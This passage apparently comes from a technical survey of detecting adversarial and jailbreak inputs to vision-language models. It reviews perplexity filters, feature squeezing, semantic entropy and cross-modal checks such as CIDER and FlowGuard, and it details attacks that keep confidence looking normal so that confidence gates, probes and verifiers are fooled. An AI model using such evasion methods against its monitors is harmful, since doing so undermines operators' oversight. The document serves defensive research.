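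The baseline was weak where unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, its AUROC for telling blog text from newspaper text was only 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper. The hope that the method would also detect attacks rested on the reasoning that attacked inputs are unusual and models are usually less confident about unusual inputs. The weakness in this reasoning is that an attacker can optimise for a confident wrong answer, whereas natural errors are not selected for confidence.

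### Perplexity filters for prompts

Perplexity filters apply the same reasoning to the prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it equals 50 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/50 based on the tokens before it. The GCG jailbreak uses optimisation to find a string to append to a harmful request, and this string is usually gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed refusing prompts with high perplexity.

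The researchers tested the filter on whole prompts and on windows, which are short stretches of the prompt. Windows help because ordinary text dilutes the high perplexity of a short suffix. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the last 10 have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 35. When the researchers changed the attack to keep perplexity low as well, it could almost always pass the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one.

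*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluates a perplexity filter against instructions that an attacker plants in material the model retrieves, such as an email. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced ordinary sentences. It added little or no computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway.

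False alarms are the other difficulty. The Gemini paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey, cites a 2023 finding by Alon and Kamfonas that a filter based on perplexity alone can flag many benign prompts. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 prompts and maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity also varied so much between prompts that any single threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter could help alongside other defences but is not practical by itself.

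The filter has a larger gap when the model is multimodal. A model built like LLaVA predicts text tokens and assigns no probabilities to the visual ones, so an image has no perplexity. The filter therefore doesn't check a perturbed photograph or the printed instructions in a FigStep image. It checks only the text, and "How does this one end?" is an ordinary sentence.

### Feature squeezing

A model can be highly confident in an answer that would change if the image changed slightly. Feature squeezing looks for this. It uses the same output probabilities as the scores above, but it measures how stable they are instead of how concentrated. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities for the original image and those for its simplified copy. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes the score as:

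$$\text{score}(x)=\lVert q(x)-q(\text{squeeze}(x))\rVert_1$$

Here $q(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities, and the score ranges from 0 to 2. If the mug photograph gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 before squeezing and 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 after, the score is 0.1. If squeezing changes another image's probabilities from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the score is 1.4. A detector that used only the maximum probability would get 0.80 for both images before squeezing.

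The usual squeezers are colour-depth reduction, which removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing, which removes large changes to a few. The detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) runs the model an extra time for each squeezer and keeps the largest score. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the detector was 99.74% accurate on a balanced test against attackers who didn't know about it, but adversarial images built for the same paper stayed below the detection threshold.

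The method assumes that squeezing does not change a model's answers on ordinary inputs. This was reasonable for classifiers that named the main object in a picture, but it is less safe for a model that answers questions about the small print on a label, because smoothing a harmless photograph can change a correct answer.

### Stated and internal confidence on degraded photographs

Most of the early evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes. But Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested confidence in two small open models that write their answers, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, including compression, motion blur, glare and low light, each at three levels. For every answer, he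 compared the model's stated confidence with its answer-span probability, which he calls internal confidence.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, whatever the accuracy. Ferdous notes that the prompt may partly explain this, since it included a worked example with a confidence of 85. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only 1 attempt out of 15.

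Internal confidence looked much better. Outside severe low light, it separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. (The paper's summary gives 0.92 to 0.99, but its full results include 0.82 and 0.85 for photographs with glare.) However, the model made only 1 to 13 errors per 100 photographs in those conditions, with just one error on the undamaged photographs. The AUROC of 0.92 for undamaged photographs means only that this one wrong answer had lower confidence than about 92% of the right ones, and the paper's confidence interval can't show where a second error would have ranked. SmolVLM's internal scores had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were indistinguishable from chance.

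Only severe low light produced many errors. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below guessing, but its average internal confidence fell by only 0.057. The AUROC was 0.62 for internal confidence and 0.68 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart with 100 photographs. The result based on the most errors therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's title. A confidence threshold set on undamaged photographs would probably have accepted most of the 78 wrong answers, whereas a simple brightness check, of the kind Ferdous recommends, would have rejected every darkened photograph before it reached the model.

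Recalibration doesn't solve this. Ferdous rescaled the stated confidences to match accuracy on undamaged photographs, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.090 to 0.002. The same rescaling widened the gap from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Rescaling a single confidence score also leaves the inputs ranked in the same order, so it can't raise a detector's AUROC.

### Ambiguous pictures and repeated sampling

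Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, got a different ranking. They tested five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on AOKVQA, whose questions require both the picture and general knowledge. Four scores based on token probabilities predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 and beat the best of those four scores on three of the five models.

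The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this. Ferdous used smaller models, four fixed options and mostly easy photographs. AOKVQA's questions are harder, and when answers are open-ended, a model may split its probability between "bag" and "a small bag" because the wording is uncertain, even though the object is not. Neither ranking should be assumed to hold for a new system, but a developer can determine the ranking with a few hundred labelled answers from that system.

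Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem. The detector samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers about the mug mean "red" and three mean "brown", the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten mean "red", it is zero.

Sampling can't reveal doubt when the model misreads the picture the same way every time. To study this, Huy and colleagues measured how certain the model was about the image itself. They passed each visual token's last-layer vector through the part of the model that turns vectors into word probabilities, then averaged the entropies of the resulting distributions to get what they call visual entropy. From a set of ambiguous pictures that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, they compared those with the highest and lowest visual entropy. Semantic entropy was high in the first group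 but low in the second, even though every answer in both groups was wrong.

Adding mild noise to the picture brought out some of the missing doubt. Visual semantic entropy, the score Huy and colleagues propose, keeps the question fixed, samples ten answers to noisy copies of the image and groups them by meaning. If $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d(p_k,p_{k'})$ is the difference in meaning between typical answers from two groups, the score is:

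$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

This method is close to feature squeezing, but uses sampled answers in place of class probabilities. It reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on AOKVQA. Much of the gain comes from the noise, because adding it to ordinary semantic entropy raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three models tested. On VILP, a set of pictures chosen to contradict what the question suggests, the new score's AUROC was only 0.65 and 0.67 on two models. The method also needs ten extra answers for each input and a second model to compare their meanings.

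In the same experiments, paraphrasing AOKVQA questions moved the combined representation of image and question more than four times as far as adding noise to the image did. When the researchers varied both at once, the answers grouped mostly by paraphrase. If a detector tests stability by rewording the question, a changed answer therefore mostly reflects the wording and gives little evidence of whether someone has tampered with the image.

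In both studies the positives are wrong answers on natural or randomly damaged images, not attacks.

### When one of two channels fails

Confidence might also show which of a system's inputs to trust. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tried this with late fusion, in which each channel has its own classifier and the system combines their probabilities. One of their systems predicts whether a Reddit post about climate will get high or low engagement from its text and a table of data on the author and community. They simulated a failure of the text channel by shifting and rescaling its values and adding noise. They did not choose the corruption to produce a particular answer, so it represents a fault rather than an attack.

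| How the Reddit system combines its channels | Error, both channels working | Error, text channel failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.227 | 0.450 |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.227 | 0.450 |
| Weighted by competence | 0.254 | 0.309 |

Shakhovska and colleagues attribute the tie to a failed channel staying confident. They may well be right, but the tie doesn't show it, because with two channels and two classes these confidence weights can never change the decision. When the channels disagree, the more confident one wins under both plain averaging and confidence weighting. Suppose the text channel gives high engagement a probability of 0.9 and the table channel gives it 0.3. The plain average is 0.60, and weighting each channel by its confidence (0.9 and 0.7) gives 0.64, so both methods choose high engagement.

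The plain average is therefore the informative row. It already follows the more confident channel, and its error nearly doubled when the text failed. The better channel alone would have had an error of 0.294, so the failed text channel must often have been the more confident one.

Competence weighting reduces an input channel's influence when its recent inputs no longer resemble those from the period when the system worked well. It measures the change by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. That takes many inputs, so it can reveal a broken sensor or a changed data feed but not a single tampered photograph. It made the Reddit system slightly worse when nothing was wrong. On data from a Ukrainian news channel, it gave no benefit when the text failed (0.482 against 0.480), because the remaining input channel was too weak to rely on.

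### Where confidence is still useful

Output confidence is most useful for detecting corruption that wasn't designed to produce a particular answer. Moderate noise, compression and glare tend to cause low-confidence errors, and a threshold can catch many of them with almost no extra computation. The operator can't use it to distinguish an attack from a greasy lens, but that hardly matters if the response is to ask for another photograph.

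Some attacks also leave the model with low confidence in its answer. An untargeted pixel attack that stops as soon as the answer changes can leave the old and new answers almost tied. A photograph of a mug with "teapot" printed on it may split the model's probability between the two words. Low confidence is a sign of trouble in these cases, although a stronger version of the same attack could make the model confident in the wrong answer.

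The scores also take little enough compute to run on every input as a first stage, which sends only low-confidence inputs to a more compute-intensive second stage. If the first stage forwards 10% of inputs and the second needs ten extra answers for each, the model generates an average of one extra answer per input instead of ten. However, attacks that produce confident outputs never reach the second stage. If 60% of attacks fall below the confidence threshold and the second stage catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 54% of attacks, and improving the second stage can't raise that above 60%. Also sending it a random sample of confident inputs would at least let the operator estimate how many attacks the first stage misses.

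## Attacks that leave confidence looking normal

A confidence threshold catches an attack only if the attacked input's confidence falls outside the range for benign inputs. A confidence-preserving attack changes the model's output while keeping its confidence within that range. Sometimes this is a side effect of a method that raises confidence, and sometimes the attacker deliberately matches the confidence of benign inputs. An answer-preserving confidence attack changes the confidence but not the answer. People often confuse these cases because each can end with a wrong answer and a normal-looking confidence score. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for the red mug.

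| Attack | Answer before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence as a by-product | "red", then "blue" | 0.80, then 0.99 |
| Confidence copied from benign inputs | "red", then "blue" | 0.80, then 0.80 |
| Answer-preserving confidence attack | "brown" both times (a blurred photograph) | 0.45, then 0.95 |

In the last row the model makes the mistake by itself. The attacker only stops the system from noticing it.

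### High confidence as a by-product

A targeted pixel attack needs a quantity to optimise, and the natural choice is the probability of the output the attacker wants. For a written answer $y_1,\dots,y_L$ to question $Q$ about image $I$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that lowers the average negative log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p(y_i\mid I+\delta,\,Q,\,y_{<i})$$

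The exponential of this loss is the answer's perplexity, which is a confidence score. An attack that reduces the loss to 0.05 produces an answer with a perplexity of 1.05, or about 95% probability per token. The attacker gets high confidence without aiming for it and may not know that a detector exists.

Attackers could already control confidence in 2016. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their three attacks succeeded every time, with or without the defence. One setting, usually written $\kappa$, controls how far the target class's raw score must lead every other class. With $K$ classes, a lead of at least $\kappa$ guarantees a probability of at least:

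$$p_{\text{target}}\ge\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

If the top answer's logit leads every other by at least 5, that guarantees a softmax confidence of 98.7% with three possible answers, but only 12.9% with 1,000. A lead of 15 guarantees more than 99.9% even with 1,000 answers. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples in a transferability test, which checks whether an input built against one model also fools another.

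The default setting is $\kappa=0$. According to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), this generally produces adversarial images close to the decision boundary, where the model is almost tied between two classes. A confidence detector tested only on such images can look very good, but the same attack with a larger $\kappa$ may evade it. Anyone judging a detector should therefore check which $\kappa$ the test used.

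### Why compositional attacks produce confident text

A compositional attack may need no optimisation. In the earlier example of the book's cover, both inputs are ordinary, so the model has no particular reason to be uncertain. If its safety training doesn't catch the combination, it answers as it would in a literature lesson, and the ending of a famous novel is easy to predict word by word. Token probabilities measure how predictable the next word is, so they can be high even when the operator doesn't allow the answer.

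The first token may be an exception. A model close to refusing might assign a probability of 0.5 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.4 to one that opens an answer, which would raise the entropy. But a harmless question can produce the same split if its answer has two natural openings, and once the model has started to answer, it can assign later tokens probabilities as high as usual. Testing this would require comparing first-token entropy on compositional attacks with entropy on harmless questions about the same images.

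### Copying the confidence of benign inputs

An attacker can also aim for a chosen confidence level. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) includes a simple version of this attack, designed to study human perception rather than to evade a detector. For each of 10,000 test images, the researchers set the attack's target confidence to the model's confidence in the original image.

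If such an attack matches its targets exactly, the attacked images have the same set of confidence scores as the originals. Confidence then separates attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.5, and a threshold with a 1% FPR catches 1% of attacks.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) present a similar method, the random confidence attack, which draws a target confidence at random for each image and moves the model's confidence towards it. They observe that the resulting scores are often less extreme and look more reasonable than those from their other attacks. An attacker trying to pass a detector would instead draw the targets from the range seen on benign inputs. The random confidence attack keeps the predicted label fixed, so it demonstrates control over confidence but not the harder task of changing the answer and controlling its confidence together.

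An adversarial input that matches the maximum probability of benign inputs may not match their entropy or energy, so a detector that uses several scores gives the attacker more values to match. The detector can also compare an input's confidence with that of similar benign inputs. A confidence of 0.80 may be normal across all benign traffic but unusually low for a simple question about the colour of a mug. An adaptive attacker who knows about these checks can include them in the attack objective.

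### Can normal confidence certify an input?

The case against relying on confidence has three premises:

1. A detector computes the confidence score from the model's output distribution.
2. The attacker can choose an input that changes this distribution.
3. Some of the distributions within the attacker's reach give the output the attacker wants and also look like distributions from benign inputs.

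A confidence score in the benign range does not prove that an input is clean. Suppose a model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.95 for both a genuine photograph of a teapot and an altered photograph of a mug, and spreads the remaining 0.05 identically over the other words. Any score computed from the distribution is the same for both photographs, so a better formula can't separate them.

The first premise holds for maximum probability and entropy, but some detectors use more than one output distribution. Feature squeezing and repeated sampling on noisy images compare the model's outputs on several versions of the input, so an attacker has to control all of those outputs. The second premise is strongest for an attacker with full access to the model. An attacker who sees only the model's text replies can still change the distribution, but has much less information with which to set a precise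 confidence level.

People often leave out the third premise, but it is the one that can fail, depending on the model. In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, high-confidence adversarial images for the defended classifier closely resembled natural images of the target class, and human annotators' labels changed too. The adversarial noise for the undefended classifier did not change the human labels. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2020 training method by Stutz and colleagues that gives adversarial inputs low confidence so that a threshold can filter them out. If training like this worked reliably on large multimodal models, normal confidence would be much better evidence of a clean input.

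Even without such training, requiring normal confidence rules out attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Adding an upper limit can also exclude attacks that drive the score too high. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes identifying these over-optimised examples with thresholds on raw scores, set from the interquartile range. Raw scores have no maximum, so an extreme one can stand out even when the probability rounds to 1.00 for both benign and attacked inputs. However, the detector needs access to the raw scores, and an attacker can stay below the upper limit by optimising less.

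Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and a confidence threshold passes 99% of benign inputs and 40% of attacks. An input that passes then has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being an attack, down from 1 in 1,000. If attackers learn to copy benign confidence, 99% of attacks pass too, and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. How strongly a pass suggests that an input is benign therefore depends on which attacks people use, and a pass can stop being evidence at all without any change to the detector.

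### Moving the confidence of image classifiers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images further from it. Every predicted label stays the same, but the classifier becomes less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its mistakes.

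The tests of ACE used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, and measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. In a black-box test, ACE raised this average from 7.0% to 43.7% for the ResNet50 network, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. For EfficientNet-B0, the average rose from 6.9% to 18.5%. The attacker built the images using other ResNet50 models as substitutes for the target, which may explain why the attack affected ResNet50 more. Pixel changes were limited to about 1.3/255, which is enough because the attack doesn't have to change the predicted class. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet-B0, under the same limit, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

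ACE also works against SelectiveNet, a system built to reject unreliable predictions, which has a separate output that determines whether to accept each one. In one version, targeting that output raised the error rate among accepted predictions from 0.67% to 7.7%. Targeting the softmax probability instead raised it to 8.3%, so an attacker can damage one confidence score by attacking another.

An attacker using ACE needs to know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could estimate this with another accurate model, or might care only about one label. Someone trying to ruin a lender, for example, could raise the model's confidence in every decision to grant a loan. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack, because accuracy doesn't change.

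Obadinma and colleagues extended the idea to four attacks: one lowers confidence, one raises it, one does whichever is more harmful for each image, and the last is the random confidence attack. For a classifier with accuracy $q$ over $K$ classes, the most harmful version can in theory raise the average gap between confidence and accuracy to $1-q/K$. With 90% accuracy and 100 classes, the gap is 0.991, close to the maximum of 1. One of their defences raises low confidence scores, assuming that a good classifier is usually right. This can narrow the gap but, like other rescaling, it can't improve how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

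*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that an attacker can manipulate the calibration of a classifier's confidence even when there is a mathematical guarantee that small perturbations can't change its predicted label. The attacker could even worsen the calibration figures that an operator monitors until the operator takes the system offline.

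### Moving the confidence of vision-language models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, applied this kind of attack to models that write their answers. The attacker has full access to the model but can change only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value. The model's whole answer must stay identical, byte for byte, so they regenerated every answer after the attack and excluded the 41 of 12,000 that differed. By one common measure of visual similarity, the altered images differed from the originals about as much as a slight crop and resize would. A minority had changes visible on close inspection.

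The tests covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about images: GQA, VQAv2 and POPE. For each combination of model and benchmark, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 1,000 questions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. They attacked seven confidence readouts:

- Answer-span probability uses only the output probabilities.
- P(IK) and SAPLMA are probes, meaning small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is right.
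- CCPS measures how stable the model's internal representation is under small disturbances, and a second version of it makes the calculation easier to differentiate.
- FULL combines the individual readouts.
- COUPLED uses only hidden-state directions closely tied to the choice of answer.

The table shows the range of results across the three benchmarks. In the clean and full-knowledge columns, each result is the median over all seven readouts. The last column covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA.

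| Model | AUROC on clean images | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker has no correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

Seven readouts, four models and three benchmarks give 84 results for the attacker who knows which answers are right. AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of them. An AUROC near zero means almost every wrong answer had higher confidence than almost every right one.

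The attacker without labels assumes that confident answers are right and unconfident ones are wrong, then lowers confidence in the former and raises it in the latter. This assumption is often wrong, so the attack does less damage, but all 24 results still fell below 0.5. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this test on only two readouts because only those had separate clean data for setting the attacker's guess.

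These AUROCs measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not clean images from attacked ones. Suppose an attack pushes the confidence scores of all right answers below every clean score and those of all wrong answers above every clean score. The AUROC for right against wrong answers is then 0. If half the answers are right, the AUROC for attacked against clean images is 0.5, yet a detector that flags both unusually low and unusually high scores would catch every attacked image. The experiment doesn't test whether attacked images would stand out in this way, but it does show that an attacker can hide a mistake from a system that uses confidence to find mistakes.

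### The one readout that held up

The exception among the 84 was COUPLED on Molmo2-4B with POPE, at 0.520. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.483 to 0.557, so the result is consistent with guessing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting AUROC into two parts. Some pairs of right and wrong answers consist of the same words, and the others don't. If $w$ is the share of pairs with the same words, then:

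$$A_{\text{attacked}}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so about half of its pairs share an answer. For the exception, Molmo2 on POPE, the formula gives $0.525\times0.567+0.475\times0.467=0.520$. The attack could not move COUPLED's scores far enough to put most of the same-answer pairs in the wrong order. On InternVL with the same benchmark, it reversed nearly all of them, and AUROC fell to 0.002. The formula only regroups the pairs, so it shows where the attack fell short but doesn't explain why Molmo2's scores moved less.

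Longer answers also resisted the attack in some cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked three models for reasoning, which produced answers with median lengths of 77 to 97 tokens, and used Molmo2's naturally longer answers as they were. P(IK) and SAPLMA fell below chance on Gemma and Molmo2 but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. None of the properties they checked, including model size and answer length, predicted this difference between models. Answer-span probability fell below chance on all four models, but it was already weak before the attack, at 0.52 to 0.63.

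### Holding the rest of the distribution in place

An attack can keep the answer fixed and still change its probability a lot, for example by raising the top token "red" from 0.50 to 0.99. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that also limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked distributions to 0.2 nats (about 0.29 bits) at every answer token.

Against SAPLMA, the restricted attack did 62% as much damage as the unrestricted one on average. On InternVL with GQA, for example, the unrestricted attack lowered AUROC from 0.810 to 0.017, and the restricted attack lowered it to 0.430, 48% of the full drop. SAPLMA's AUROC stayed below chance under the restricted attack in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the attack did 36% of the full damage on average, and AUROC stayed below chance in only four combinations.

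The 0.2-nat limit still left the attack considerable room on three of the models, where it is 22 to 68 times the divergence caused by changing pixel values by a single level. The Gemma results are stronger evidence because a one-level change already moves that model's distribution by 0.11 nats, and under the limit its sampled answers varied no more than they do between two clean runs. Between 83% and 93% of the damage to Gemma's performance remained under the limit.

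SAPLMA and P(IK) use hidden states, which can change while the output distribution stays almost the same, so adding internal information gave the attacker something else to manipulate. The test doesn't establish the same result for answer-span probability, which the divergence limit constrains directly, though one token's probability can still change by as much as 0.32 at a divergence of 0.2 nats.

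### What happens to a deployed gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used FULL as a confidence gate, which accepts only answers that score above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. They then attacked answer-span probability, rather than the FULL score, and tested the resulting images on the gate. In the worst case, InternVL on POPE, 84.8% of the wrong answers went from rejected to accepted.

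The next table adjusts the results to each model's natural error rate. It gives the share of accepted answers that were correct on one benchmark per model.

| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, clean images | Gate, attack on answer-span probability | Gate, attack on the gate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B, POPE | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Molmo2-4B, POPE | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
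| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, GQA | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, GQA | 75.2% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 56.5% |

The attack on answer-span probability made the gate worse than accepting every answer in eight of the twelve combinations, and the attack on the gate itself did so in all twelve. These are worst-case figures, because the attacker alters every image and knows which answers are right. If only one image in a thousand were attacked, the gate's overall accuracy would hardly change, but the attacked images could still get through at the same high rates, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

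### Better probes and a second model

Retraining the probes didn't solve the problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained them on attacked images with an objective that rewarded stable scores. For Gemma on POPE, the lightest version of this training gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The strongest version raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. The best result under attack for any model was 0.536, just short of the preset success threshold of 0.55. They left the models unchanged, so retraining the whole model might do better.

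They also tried a verifier, a second model that receives the image, question and answer and judges whether the answer is right. The table shows its AUROC averaged over twelve pairs of answering model and verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, using images built against the answering model | 0.571 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
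| Numerical confidence score | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

On images built only against the answering model, the verifier remained somewhat useful, while that model's own readout had an AUROC of about 0.05. Attackers who saw the verifier's decisions did not clearly do better than those with no access, but attackers who saw its numerical score did. The full-access average includes some pairs with only approximate gradients. Across the nine pairs with exact gradients, the average was 0.223. A verifier therefore offers protection if the operator keeps it and its scores private, although it was less accurate on clean images than most of the internal readouts.

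The attack on the answering model also depends on what the attacker can access. An image built to attack one model lowered the AUROC of answer-span probability on another by at most 0.05, and a single perturbation applied to every image had little more effect than random noise. The threat is therefore most direct for operators who use published weights and accept images from strangers.

Strong JPEG compression shrank the range over which the attacker could move P(IK) to 38–76% of its original width, but it also corrupted 3% to 36% of the model's answers. Randomized smoothing, which averages a score over several noisy copies of the input, kept SAPLMA's AUROC at 0.78 for LLaVA on GQA when the attack images were built without accounting for smoothing. When the attacker did account for it, AUROC fell to 0.20.

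Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that sample several answers and compare their meanings, such as visual semantic entropy. These may be harder to manipulate, because the attacker has to control the spread of many answers instead of one score. The smoothing result is a good reason to test whether they are harder to manipulate before relying on them.

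## Comparing text-only, image-only and joint predictions

A model can be equally confident in two answers that it reached in very different ways. To tell them apart, a detector can compare each answer with the same model's predictions from the text alone and from the image alone.

### Earlier consistency checks

Engineers who combine several sensors already used checks of this kind. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang and colleagues trained a network to find the odd one out among inputs such as video, motion and sound, so that the system could rely on the others. With three inputs, a system can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. A model that receives one image and one text has no majority to rely on, and in a compositional attack neither input has to be false.

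Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared the meanings of the image and the text instead. Their detector, CIDER, targets pixel attacks. They reasoned that an image optimised to draw out a harmful answer takes on some of the harmful request's meaning, and that denoising should remove part of it. CIDER turns the text and the image into vectors, denoises the image in 350 small steps and checks the cosine similarity every 50 steps. It flags the input if the similarity ever drops by more than a threshold $\tau$:

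$$\cos(E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{image}})-\cos(E_{\text{text}},E_{\text{denoised}})>\tau$$

CIDER uses the drop in similarity because the similarity itself varies too much between requests. Xu and colleagues paired 40 harmful requests with clean and attacked images. The attacked image was almost always closer to a given request than the clean one was, but across all the requests, the similarity ranges for clean and attacked images overlapped.

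CIDER caught about 80% of 800 attacks that used VAJM images, and 94% of attacks made with another pixel method. On LLaVA, the VAJM attacks' success rate fell from 60% to zero, so the fifth that CIDER missed would apparently have failed anyway. But CIDER also made models much less useful for ordinary requests, lowering their MM-Vet scores by about 30%, even though the threshold was meant to pass 95% of clean images. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to CIDER refusing every flagged input outright. The way they set the threshold may also matter, because they paired the clean images with harmful requests unrelated to them. An MM-Vet question is about its picture, so denoising can remove the detail that made the picture and question similar.

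*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks the model's description of the image. The model writes a caption, a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from it, and the detector compares the new picture's embedding with the input image's. If an altered photograph of a mug makes the model write "a teapot", the new picture will show a teapot and its similarity to the photograph will be low. Across 12 combinations of model and attack, a version that picks its generator and encoders at random had detection accuracies from 0.67 to 0.99. The lowest was on MiniGPT-4, where another detector, CIDER, reached 0.85.

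Neither method would help with the earlier example of a book's cover and the question "How does this one end?" The cover has no perturbation for CIDER to remove, and MirrorCheck would generate a similar cover from an accurate caption. Both methods check the image's meaning, but not how the model combines the image with the question.

### FlowGuard's three runs

FlowGuard compares the model's own predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together. In a plain-language summary of the method, Yeon and colleagues explain that these predictions tend to agree on normal inputs, but an attack can make the image and text appear to push the model toward conflicting predictions.

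Each of FlowGuard's three runs gives a distribution over the first token of the reply: $P_t$ from the text alone, $P_v$ from the image with a neutral prompt ("Describe this image"), and $P_m$ from the image and text together. FlowGuard reduces these three distributions to four numbers, which Yeon and colleagues call a FlowVector:

$$U_v=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\,\|\,P_t)\qquad\qquad U_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_m\,\|\,P_v)$$

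$$R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v)\qquad\qquad S=\frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_m)$$

Visual uniqueness, $U_v$, is large when adding the image moves the prediction far from what the text alone suggested. Text uniqueness, $U_t$, is large when adding the question moves it far from the image-only prediction. Redundancy, $R$, measures how well the two single-modality predictions agree. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

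$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Measured in bits, this is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Synergy, $S$, is positive when the joint prediction is more certain than the single-modality predictions are on average.

An Isolation Forest then turns the four numbers into an anomaly score. Yeon and colleagues fitted one for each model, using only benign questions. The forest has 100 trees, and each tree repeatedly picks one of the four numbers at random and splits the examples at a random value until every example stands alone. An unusual input ends up alone after only a few splits. If $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of splits needed for input $x$, and $c(n)$ is the average to expect in a random tree with $n$ examples, the score is:

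$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

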